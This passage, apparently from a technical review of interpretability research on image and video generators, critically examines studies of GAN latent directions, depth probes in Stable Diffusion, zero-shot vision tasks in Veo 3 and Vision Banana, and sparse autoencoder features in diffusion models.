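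The predicted masks differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.099 per pixel (the mean absolute error), where 0 is perfect and 1 is wrong everywhere. Voynov and Babenko described this result as competitive with other methods of the time that used the same amount of supervision.

They also described the direction as one that earlier methods would have had difficulty finding, and nobody seems to have looked for it. But no forecast made beforehand shows that experts would have failed to think of it. The direction is otherwise familiar, since it has a plain description and a person who has seen it work on a few pictures can predict what it will do to the next one. It may also have an ordinary origin. Many photographs of objects on the web have plain white backgrounds, so representing whether a background is plain white would help a generator imitate photographs.

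The result was also hard to call unsupervised, because BigGAN had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a class label for each one, and Voynov and Babenko had picked out the direction by looking through the candidates. Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020) addressed both problems in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*. They used BigBiGAN, which had learned from the same photographs without the labels, and extracted 120 candidate directions. For each candidate, they fitted two fixed colour changes and measured how well applying one or the other to each pixel reproduced the shifted picture. Among the candidates that fitted well, they chose the one whose two colour changes differed most. This direction lightened the object and darkened the background.

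In its basic form, the new version's masks had an IoU of 0.626 with the correct masks on ECSSD, compared with 0.648 for the BigGAN version. The score rose to 0.684 after the researchers matched the generated pictures more closely to real ones and filtered out bad masks. So the network did not need class labels to learn the distinction between object and background. The automatic selection is less impressive, because people designed its rule after they had already seen a direction that separates the two. *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* (2021) later used a related rule, based on relative brightness, to find such directions in other GANs.

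In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) also found a direction that removes the background, using a different method. They trained a set of directions so that each one changes the activations in one layer of the generator in a similar way across pictures, and in a different way from the other directions. They did this on BigGAN's pictures of a single class, the bulbul (a songbird), and then applied the directions to other classes. The direction that removed the background behind a bulbul also removed it behind a teapot. Another direction, which made the bird sit on a branch, made a bulldog stand up or sit down.

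The saliency result is modest evidence of generality, because a direction that the generator learned in order to make pictures was also useful for a different task. However, the transfer was mostly done by people, who recognised what the direction did, thought of a use for it and trained a second network for that task.

### What the unreadable directions might be

Voynov and Babenko had eleven people, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, rate the directions. Each person saw what a direction did to ten random pictures and judged whether it worked consistently across them and whether it affected a single factor that was easy to interpret. A direction scored 1 if the person said yes to both and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average score over all raters and directions, and the same average for random directions and for the coordinate axes of the latent space.

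| Generator | Random directions | Coordinate axes | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The method clearly helped on digits and anime faces, but on celebrity faces it did no better than picking directions at random. On BigGAN, it did only slightly better than the coordinate axes, though it found more directions that change the geometry of the picture, for example by zooming or rotating. These made up 45 percent of the interpretable directions it learned, compared with 17 percent of the interpretable axes. BigGAN's axes are probably interpretable because the model feeds parts of the latent code directly into different layers. The reconstructor identified these axes less accurately than random directions (66 percent against 76),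 yet people found them much easier to interpret, so directions that are easier to distinguish are not always easier to interpret.

These averages depend heavily on what the raters are asked. In the *LatentCLR* study, 100 people judged whether the change made by each of 32 directions was meaningful, and on average they answered "yes" for only 14.4. The roughly 80 percent that the paper reports includes every answer except a plain "no".

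About three quarters of the ratings for anime faces were zero. A direction could be rated zero because it changed different faces in different ways, changed several things at once, or did almost nothing. It could also be rated zero because it consistently changed a single thing for which the rater had no concept. Only the last would be an unfamiliar abstraction, and the rating protocol cannot distinguish it from the others.

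Many directions in a GAN do almost nothing. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast the picture changes as the code moves. For a small step $\delta$ from a code $z$, the squared perceptual distance between the two pictures is approximately

$$d^2(z, z+\delta) \approx \delta^{T} H \delta.$$

Each eigenvector of the matrix $H$ is a direction in the latent space, and its eigenvalue gives the rate at which the picture changes along that direction. In the GANs that Wang and Ponce tested, the rates spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change. They showed pictures from four GANs to 185 people. Along the slowest directions, 48.5 percent reported seeing any change, compared with 93.5 percent along the fastest, even though the steps along the fastest directions were several times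 smaller. People who saw a change along the slowest directions found it somewhat harder to describe.

This also makes it risky to count directions. If $u$ turns a head and $v$ does almost nothing, then $u + v$ turns the head too. So $u$ and $u + v$ can be far apart in latent space and still represent the same change.

Mixtures of familiar factors seem a more likely explanation for most of the anime results than directions that do nothing. The reconstructor identified the learned directions 99 percent of the time, so the changes must have been visible, at least to a network. It also identified random anime directions 85 percent of the time, although raters marked none of those as interpretable. Random directions presumably mix whatever factors the generator has, so we would expect a mixture of familiar factors to produce changes that a network can recognise but people cannot interpret.

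Another method, *GANSpace* (2020), also suggests that some directions mix several changes. It uses the principal components of the activations in an early layer of a GAN, which are the directions in which those activations vary most. In StyleGAN2, a face generator, one such direction rotated the head but also altered the person's apparent gender and identity. Applying the shift only in the earliest layers gave a fairly pure rotation. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) found that *GANSpace* directions can be highly entangled and that they became cleaner with independent component analysis, which looks for components that are statistically independent rather than just uncorrelated. In these cases, a better method turned a confusing change into a readable one while the generator stayed the same, as the opacity reading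 predicts.

The anime directions could still include an unfamiliar abstraction. A good way to look for one would be to give people the reconstructor's task. They would study examples of each direction, then see new pairs of faces and say which direction had produced each change. A learned direction would be a serious candidate if it had a consistent effect, people stayed near chance on it after long practice, and better methods could not split it into familiar parts. Testing people on random directions too would show how badly they do on ordinary mixtures.

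### A vocabulary from people's own descriptions

Raters who can only answer yes or no also cannot report what they saw. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) let people describe each change in their own words. They used a BigGAN trained on labelled photographs of 365 kinds of place. Because random directions usually change many things at once, they searched for directions that altered the activations in a chosen layer as little as possible, which tended to limit the change in the picture. They found 1,280 such directions, applied each to pictures of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (here an outdoor market), and collected 5,120 descriptions.

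After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once. Some were objects or colours. Others, such as "festive" and "eerie", are unlikely to appear in a list of object classes. A typical description had several terms, so the researchers assumed that directions add up like words:

$$d(\text{tall red building}) \approx d(\text{tall}) + d(\text{red}) + d(\text{building}).$$

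They then solved for one direction per word by minimising

$$\|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2.$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction that somebody described, each row of $W$ records which words the description contained, and each row of $E$ is the unknown direction for one word. The $\lambda$ term keeps the word directions from growing too long.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested the results by showing people a new picture and four altered versions of it, and asking which alteration matched a given word. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. People were right 66 percent of the time when the new picture showed the same kind of place as the descriptions, and 44 percent when they had to recognise two words combined. When the researchers moved a word to a different kind of place, average accuracy was 39 percent. The paper describes this as recognition "a majority of the time", but 39 percent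 is not a majority. Some individual cases were still striking, such as a direction that put snow on a medina although the medina photographs in training had none.

Most of what people could recognise in the directions was rather basic. Among the most frequent words, people recognised attributes 79 percent of the time, objects 64 percent and geometry 47 percent. Nearly all the attributes concerned colour or light. Agreement between describers was a weak sign that a direction was special. With ten descriptions per direction, similarity in meaning was 0.393 for the selected directions, 0.375 for random ones and 0.343 for those from *GANSpace*.

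The experiment found many concepts that no researcher had listed, but it could only output words that people already used. If a direction consistently changed something that people noticed but could not name, they had to describe whatever else they saw. The regression would then assign part of the change to those words and leave the rest in its error term.

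## Depth and shape in image and video generators

People found geometry words the hardest group to recognise in Schwettmann and colleagues' GAN directions, but larger generators offer some of the clearest evidence that models learn geometry without labels. A photograph records the colour of the light at each pixel but not how far the light travelled. A model that draws convincing streets still has to make distant cars smaller than near ones and hide whatever is behind a nearer object, and keeping track of distance would help. Depth is also convenient to look for because researchers have good tools for estimating it in pictures.

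### Depth inside a diffusion model

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) looked for a representation of depth in version 1 of Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that generates pictures from text. It is a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a VAE's compressed code for the picture instead of from the pixels. The training pictures had captions but no depth measurements.

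The researchers generated 1,000 pictures from different prompts, with 15 denoising steps each, and used two existing networks to label the finished pictures. MiDaS estimated how far away each pixel was relative to the others, and TRACER outlined the most prominent object. They removed pictures that were corrupted, offensive or without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and those in which TRACER found no object. They trained the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

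A layer of the diffusion network holds a list of activations $a(p)$ for every position $p$ in a coarse grid laid over the picture. The depth probe computes

$$\hat d(p) = w \cdot a(p)$$

and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture. In one of the layers where this worked best, the grid was 16 by 16 and each list had 1,280 numbers. The weights $w$ are the same at every position, so if the probe succeeds, a single direction in activation space tracks distance. The probe also cannot compare a position with its neighbours. If judging distance requires such comparisons, the network must already have made them.

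The researchers trained a separate depth probe for each layer at each denoising step, and a similar set of probes to separate the prominent object from the background. They scored the object probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area where two regions overlap divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They scored the depth probes by the root mean squared difference from MiDaS's map, where lower is better.

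| Activations | Object outline (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Diffusion network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Diffusion network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so they were not just finding chance patterns in a large number of activations. They also did badly on the VAE, except for the object outline once the picture was finished. A linear probe therefore could not read depth from the compressed picture, so the diffusion network must have computed it.

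The probes succeeded surprisingly early. They roughly outlined the object at step 2 and recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise. TRACER could not find the objects in these noisy pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11. It is probably unfair to conclude from this that the network is well ahead of human viewers. At every step, subtracting all the noise the network predicts gives a blurry guess at the finished picture, and a person might make out the room in that guess much sooner than in the noisy picture. MiDaS and TRACER were also built for clean images.

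To find out whether the network uses these directions, Chen and colleagues changed the activations during generation. They shifted the outline of an object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations in several layers until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and let the denoising continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They made these changes during the first five steps, because later changes did not move the object effectively. Over roughly 1,850 attempts, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. Shifting the whole depth map in a similar way reduced the median depth error relative to the shifted map from 1.02 to 0.63.

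The baseline in both cases was the unchanged picture. A random change of the same size to the activations would have been a stricter baseline, though it seems unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. In a few hand-prepared examples, the researchers also copied an object's depth values to another part of the map and changed them to represent a greater distance. A second object appeared there in the picture, sometimes smaller and sometimes out of focus. Together with the probes, these interventions meet Freiesleben's two conditions for a representation.

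The probes learned to match the outputs of MiDaS and TRACER, which can both be wrong, and the same two networks measured the effects of the interventions. Removing nearly 40 percent of the pictures also left a cleaner set than the model normally produces. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between the trained and random networks.

### Generators that learned without captions

Captions may have helped Stable Diffusion separate the prominent object from the background, since a phrase like "a dog on a beach" names the dog. They are much less likely to have helped it learn how far away each part of the beach was. StyleGAN is a cleaner test because its usual versions are trained on images without captions.

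*StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) describes a search for offsets in StyleGAN's latent space that make it draw a depth map instead of a photograph. Let $G(w)$ be the picture that StyleGAN draws from an internal code $w$, and let $P$ be an existing network that estimates depth. The search looks for the offset $d$ that minimises

$$\big|\,P(G(w)) - G(w + d)\,\big|,$$

averaged over the pixels. Adding $d$ to the code then produces a depth map of the scene that $w$ alone would have produced. Other offsets give surface normals (the direction that each part of a surface faces), albedo (a surface's own colour without the effects of lighting), shading and object masks.

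In one respect, this result is stranger than a successful probe, because StyleGAN was never rewarded in training for drawing depth maps, yet taking a fixed step in its latent space makes it produce them. But finding that step still required an existing depth network to supply the target.

*Generative Models* (2023) reports similar findings in more kinds of generator. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small trainable correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. With these corrections, almost all the models tested could output surface normals, depth, albedo and shading. They included Stable Diffusion, two versions of StyleGAN, and VQGAN, which generates pictures as sequences of tokens. LoRA can teach a model something new, so these results are weaker evidence that the models already had the information than success with a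 linear probe would be. But 250 examples were enough for surface normals, which seems too few to teach a model about surface shape from scratch.

### Asking a video model for the answer

All of these methods require access to a model's internals. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tested Veo 3, a video generator from their employer, Google DeepMind, by prompting it. They supplied a first frame and a typed request, such as turning the background white, and checked whether the eight-second video followed the request. They call this zero-shot because the model gets no extra training or added parts for the task. They generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves.

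| Task | Successful videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred picture | 12 |
| Outline the edges of objects | 11 |
| Show an object from all sides | 11 |
| Turn the background white | 10 |
| Complete a 4×4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 4 |
| Guide a mouse through a maze | 2 |
| Add colour to a picture | 1 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability, and a rate near 1 to show that it is reliable. One success in 12 is weak evidence, since a model that varies its output may produce the right video by luck. A language model also rewrites each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and the researchers think the language model probably solved the Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model that accepts pictures, could not reliably solve the mazes, the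 symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task by itself.

The paper reports more data for seven tasks, and most of the headline scores are for the best of ten videos. On 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects, Veo 3's coloured masks had an average IoU of 0.74 with the correct masks. That score uses the best frame from the ten videos, which a user couldn't pick out without already having the correct masks. The score fell to 0.66 when the prompt asked for a white background instead of a green one, possibly because green screens are common in video.

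A counting task shows how much ten attempts can raise a score. Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture against a white background, and the researchers counted them in the last frame. The best of ten videos had the right number for up to 93 percent of the pictures. Guessing a number from 1 to 9 ten times would succeed with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 0.69.$$

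Veo 3 was therefore well above chance, but by less than one might think from the 93 percent figure. Its predecessor, Veo 2, was around chance. The improvement was larger on 5×5 mazes. Veo 2 solved 14 percent of them in at least one of ten attempts, and Veo 3, which came out about half a year later, solved 78 percent.

Veo 3's failures included depth maps and surface normals. When prompted for a depth map with a given colour scale, it could separate the foreground from the background but generally could not show intermediate distances. When prompted for surface normals, it gave some surfaces the right colours but coloured two similar cubes differently. Yet it rotated the view around an object in 11 of 12 videos, which would be difficult without some information about the object's shape. Veo 3 probably uses more geometric information to generate a scene than its depth and surface-normal maps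 show, but confirming this would require probing its activations.

Success also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern of coloured squares, ten versions of the prompt gave success rates from 4 to 68 percent when the squares were random. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their results are a lower bound on what the model can do. This is reasonable for the failures, since a different prompt might have succeeded. But a user who writes one prompt and generates one video will often get worse results than the scores suggest.

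Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* For their 59-item benchmark, MME-CoF, experts chose problems in 12 categories, including geometry, counting, charts and medical images, and rewrote them as instructions for a video. Six models from four families (Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Seedance) each produced six videos per item. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as how well it followed the instructions and how stable it looked.

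No model averaged as much as 2. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. These averages overstate how well the models solved the problems, because they include scores for smooth and stable pictures. On following the instructions, the criterion closest to solving the problem, Veo 3 scored 0.54 and Sora 2 scored 0.59. Kling scored 0.01 on instructions but had the highest stability score, 2.43.

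Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 could usually locate a conspicuous object and handle a simple spatial layout. It did worse when objects were small or the viewpoint changed, and it failed on tasks that required many steps. The motion in its videos often looked plausible but broke physical constraints. Guo and colleagues conclude that video models cannot yet reason reliably without help, and that their behaviour depends more on surface patterns than on general principles.

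This conclusion conflicts with Wiedemer and colleagues less than it might seem to, because Guo and colleagues deliberately chose problems that require reasoning and averaged over attempts instead of taking the best one. Veo 3 scored highest on spatial layout in real scenes (2.10) and lowest on medical images (0.30), but with about five items per category, differences between categories may depend on just one or two problems. Both studies are compatible with a model that has learned a good deal about how scenes look but is unreliable when it has to follow exact rules. Both tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

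### Turning perception into image generation

Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, the extra training that gets a language model to follow requests in the expected form. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave that kind of training to Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. They continued training it on its original data, with a small share of computer vision examples mixed in. The resulting model, Vision Banana, outputs an ordinary colour picture for every task, which a short program converts into a mask or a map of distances.

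Suppose a user wants to know which pixels of a photograph show a skateboard. The prompt asks the model to paint the skateboard pure yellow, with red, green and blue values of (255, 255, 0), and everything else black, (0, 0, 0). The model draws a picture in which the colours are only approximately right. To decode it, the program assigns each pixel to whichever of the two colours is closer. For a slightly dull yellow pixel at (243, 238, 21), the squared distances are

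$$12^2 + 17^2 + 21^2 = 874 \quad\text{to yellow},$$

$$243^2 + 238^2 + 21^2 = 116{,}134 \quad\text{to black},$$

so the pixel belongs to the skateboard. The same method works for any list of objects, as long as the prompt gives each one a colour. Problems can arise where two objects meet. If people are red and trees are green, a blurred boundary between them may be olive, and if the prompt has made cars olive, the program will find a thin car there.

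When the prompt asks for every price tag or every croissant separately, nobody knows in advance how many colours to list, so the model chooses them. A longer program then groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and discards thin strips along the edges.

Depth requires a scale that runs from zero to infinity. Gabeur and colleagues convert a distance of $d$ metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

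$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}.$$

This number gives a position on a path along the edges of the cube of all possible colours, from black to white. A distance of 1 metre becomes 0.17, 10 metres becomes 0.75, and 40 metres becomes 0.96, so nearby distances get most of the colours. An error of 0.01 in the model's colour on this scale changes the decoded distance by about 0.4 metres at 10 metres, but by 5 to 8 metres at 40 metres. Surface normals are simpler to encode, because a direction has three components and a colour has three channels.

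The table compares Vision Banana with the best "zero-shot" model, which in this paper means one that had not trained on the benchmark's own data. The last column gives the best score the paper lists for a model that had trained on that data. Higher scores are better except for surface normals.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best zero-shot rival | Trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
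| Find an object from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 |
| Find an object that takes reasoning to identify (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 65.0 |
| Outline every instance of a thing (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 |
| Distance in metres, average of four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | – |
| Surface normals, average error | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) | – |

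SAM 3 specializes in segmentation, Depth Anything 3 in depth, and Lotus-2 in surface geometry. One model matching all three with the same weights is impressive. The model also kept its original ability to generate and edit images. People preferred its images to the untuned model's 53.5 percent of the time, and its edits 47.8 percent of the time.

Vision Banana's average leads in depth and surface normals both depend on one dataset, a collection of indoor scenes called DIODE. The depth score is the share of pixels for which the estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. On DIODE, Vision Banana scored 0.917 and Depth Anything 3 scored 0.838, but Depth Anything 3 did better on two of the other three datasets. Without DIODE, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by about 0.944 to 0.933. For surface normals, Vision Banana's error on DIODE was 13.8 degrees against 18.6 for Lotus-2,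 while Lotus-2 had slightly smaller errors on the other three datasets, one of which it had trained on. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes that is not part of the four-dataset average, Vision Banana scored 0.643 for depth, well below the 0.840 of a specialist model called UniK3D.

However, Vision Banana had a harder depth estimation task than some competing models. It learned metric depth only from rendered scenes, and it never received camera settings such as focal length, which Depth Anything 3 uses. Without these settings, a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, so the model has to rely on how big things usually are. In an informal test, one of the researchers photographed a temple in Kyoto with a phone. The model estimated that one point was 13.7 metres away, compared with 12.9 metres on an online map.

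Vision Banana's large lead on SA-Co/Gold comes mostly from Gemini. Many of the benchmark's prompts name something that is not in the picture, and the researchers had not tuned Vision Banana to return an empty mask. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check whether the object was present, and asked Vision Banana for an outline only if it was. The benchmark multiplies a score for detecting presence by a score for the outlines. On the outlines, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and DINO-X scored 55.2. If DINO-X had Gemini's presence score of 0.84 instead of its own 0.38, its total would be roughly 46. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that the other models would also benefit from this step. In the reasoning task, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description before Vision Banana received it.

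The paper's main claim is that learning to generate images had already given Nano Banana Pro the representations it needed, and that tuning only taught it how to present the answers. The breadth of the results and some transfer between tasks support this. For example, the tuned model could pick out the crescent-shaped croissants in a picture and nothing else, although the researchers had trained it to follow such detailed descriptions only in a different kind of segmentation task. But the paper describes the tuning data as small without giving an amount, and other models had labelled the pictures for the segmentation tasks. The best test would be to give the same tuning to a network of the same size that had not learned to generate images. If that network did much worse, the difference would be due to the earlier training.

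Nano Banana Pro is a closed model, so outsiders can't run this test or check whether its original training data included depth maps and coloured masks, which are common in computer vision papers on the web. The model also learned from text, so the earlier work on StyleGAN is better evidence of what a model can learn from pictures alone, although it provides much less evidence of how useful the representations are.

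### Familiar variables that transfer

People were familiar with depth, surface normals and object masks long before these experiments. Painters have written about distance and shading for centuries, and computer graphics programs routinely calculate surface normals. A person can usually tell which of two chairs in a photograph is nearer, so people would pass a prediction test on depth with little or no training. The only surprise was when the diffusion model computes depth, which doesn't change the concept of depth.

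These familiar variables are also among the most widely useful that researchers have found in generators. The offset and LoRA experiments recovered them from several kinds of model, and one lightly tuned generator matched specialist models on tasks that used to require separate systems. So an abstraction can be familiar to people and still transfer widely. Whether such transfer amounts to generality is a separate question, but the evidence for the transfer does not depend on people having failed to predict what the model learned.

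However, this evidence has the bias toward familiar concepts that Pierucci and colleagues describe, and the benchmarks add to it because each measures a task people already wanted computers to do. No benchmark would directly measure a variable that nobody has thought of, even one as useful as depth, though such a variable might still contribute to Vision Banana's results unnoticed.

Researchers' access to a model's internals also affects what they find. A linear probe read a fairly detailed depth map from Stable Diffusion's activations, while Veo 3, a newer model, could not draw one on request. This difference may be due more to the method than to the models. A useful next step would be to find the depth direction in an open generator, tune the generator as Gabeur and colleagues did, and then remove the direction. If its depth maps got worse but its object masks did not, depth, a familiar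 variable, would explain only part of the transfer, and researchers could look for what explains the rest.

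## Sparse autoencoder features in diffusion models

The depth probes could only detect a variable that researchers had chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions from the activations, and people then try to work out what each direction responds to. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models and began to apply it to text-to-image models around 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

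A layer of a network often has more properties to represent than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent fur, water and brick. It can give each property its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{fur}} = (1,\ 0), \quad f_{\text{water}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_{\text{brick}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The first neuron's value is then 1 for fur and −0.5 for either water or brick, so anyone looking only at that neuron would find it confusing. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works because one patch of a picture rarely shows many properties at once. If fur, water and brick were all equally present, their directions would cancel and both neurons would be at zero.

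An SAE is a way to undo superposition. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, write its two halves as

$$s = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list $s$ with one coefficient per feature, and $\sigma$ sets most of these to zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get $h'$, an approximation of $h$. The directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. In the version that He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use in *CASL*, training minimises

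$$\|h - h'\|^2 + \lambda\,\|s\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, so it penalises the SAE for using many features at once.

Suppose the SAE has already learned the three directions above, and a patch of river produces the activations $h = 2f_{\text{water}} = (-1,\ 1.73)$. A simple encoder takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, which gives −1 for fur, 2 for water and −1 for brick, and replaces the negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds $h$ exactly from the resulting coefficients, (0, 2, 0). The coefficients (1, 3, 1) would also rebuild $h$ exactly, because the three directions add up to zero, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ their sparsity penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for (0, 2, 0).

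The penalty also makes training favour coefficients that are slightly too small. Lowering the water coefficient to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Many recent SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest coefficients, a rule known as TopK. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so a complicated patch can have more active features than a plain one.

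Sparsity is an inductive bias in Locatello and colleagues' sense, because training an SAE favors the variables that need the fewest active features per input. This bias is often sensible, but it can be wrong. If whiskers and pointed ears nearly always appear together, one feature for both is sparser than two, even if the network uses them separately.

### What SAEs found in text-to-image models

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image diffusion model that can generate an image in one to four denoising steps. They trained SAEs on four of the blocks through which the prompt influences the image. Each block works on a 16 by 16 grid of positions, so 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million lists of activations per block. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which 160 could be active at each position.

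To describe a feature, the researchers looked at pictures with a high average activation for it, along with heatmaps of where it was active. To test whether the feature affected the picture, they added its direction $f$ to the block's output at chosen positions:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. This is called steering. For example, steering with one feature added tiger texture to the area that the researchers had marked.

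In a case study, they examined the nine most active features in each block for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In a block that adds local details, they could describe eight of the nine features, such as the tops of tents, suit buttons and the lower jaws of animals. Changing a feature had the effect they expected in six cases. One of the exceptions was a feature whose examples clearly showed pavilions. In another block, whose role is less well understood, they could again describe eight of the nine, but changing most of them had only subtle effects.

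Some features in that second block have no common name but are easy to describe, like the overhang feature in the imaginary street model. One is active on the bottom right part of faces, and another along the left border of the main object.

The researchers could therefore describe 16 of the 18 features in these two blocks. This is a small sample from an early version of their SAEs, and they were judging their own method. They also picked the most active features for one prompt, so the result is weak evidence about rare features.

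In a larger test of steering, Surkov and colleagues used 296 pairs of prompts across nine categories of edit. The prompts in each pair differed in one respect, such as "pig" instead of "bunny". While the model was generating the picture for the original prompt, they copied in the features from the new prompt's picture that differed most. For the same amount of overall change, copying SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than copying single neurons did, in every category except deleting an object. A simpler method, copying all the activations without an SAE, was also highly effective. Features can therefore divide an edit into smaller parts, but steering does not require finding the right features.

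Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99 percent of the SAE features were dead, meaning they were almost never active. The variance of FLUX.1's activations is concentrated in a few dozen directions, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations reasonably well by modelling only those. After the researchers rescaled the activations to give every direction the same variance, fewer than 30 percent of the features were dead.

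They then measured interpretability automatically. They showed pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active areas painted blue, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that accepts images. The model wrote one explanation for all of the pictures, then judged whether single pictures fitted it. A feature's score was the accuracy of these judgments. SAE features generally scored higher than single neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. The researchers report histograms of accuracy rather than the share of features that passed, so the results cannot be compared directly with the 16 out of 18 from SDXL Turbo.

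This is a prediction test with a language model in place of the person. A low score is as ambiguous as the low ratings of the anime directions, since the feature may be meaningless or may be consistent but hard to put into words. Dictionaries with similarly high scores can also contain different kinds of features. Shabalin and colleagues tried a second type of dictionary, made of actual activations from the data, and it scored about as well as the SAEs. But it mostly contained colours, textures and regions, while the SAEs had more concrete objects such as hats and faces.

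Steering FLUX.1 worked only when the feature suited the prompt. A feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Perhaps a later layer can adjust what earlier layers have laid out but cannot replace it. Because steering depends on the prompt, a failed test is weak evidence against a feature unless the researchers tried several prompts.

Both models learned from captioned pictures, and Surkov and colleagues placed their SAEs where the captions influence the model, so we should expect features for collars and party decorations there. The left-border feature is more interesting because few captions mention the left border of the picture.

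### Searching with and without a target

A dictionary for a whole model mostly contains what varies across millions of different prompts. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, instead looked for variations that the prompt leaves open. A request for a picture of an elf may produce a Christmas helper or an armoured warrior, depending only on the random noise at the start. Their method looks for the directions behind such differences without anyone listing them:

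1. Generate thousands of pictures from one prompt, such as "A picture of a monster".
2. Pick two of them, add noise to the code of the first, $z^{(i)}$, and let the model predict the clean picture, $\hat z$.
3. Compute the squared error $\|\hat z - z^{(j)}\|^2$, where $z^{(j)}$ is the code of the second picture.
4. Calculate how a small change to the internal code of the word "monster" would change this error.

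The last step gives a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the word's code to make the first picture more like the second. The researchers collected 10,000 gradients per word and broke them down into directions with either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind *GANSpace*. The inputs to this SAE are therefore gradients on a word's code, not activations inside the generator.

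Skierś and colleagues checked the method on a small diffusion model that draws coloured shapes. Squares varied only in colour, which takes three numbers to describe. Triangles also varied in size, so they took four, and circles varied in colour, size and position, so they took six. The method used gradients to estimate these totals, and gave three, four and eight. Moving along the two extra directions for circles changed the picture six to nine times as much as moving along random directions, so they were not just noise in the estimate. Skierś and colleagues think the model had not learned the data perfectly. Its training inputs covered only nine dimensions of a 64-dimensional space, and training did not constrain how it would respond outside those nine.

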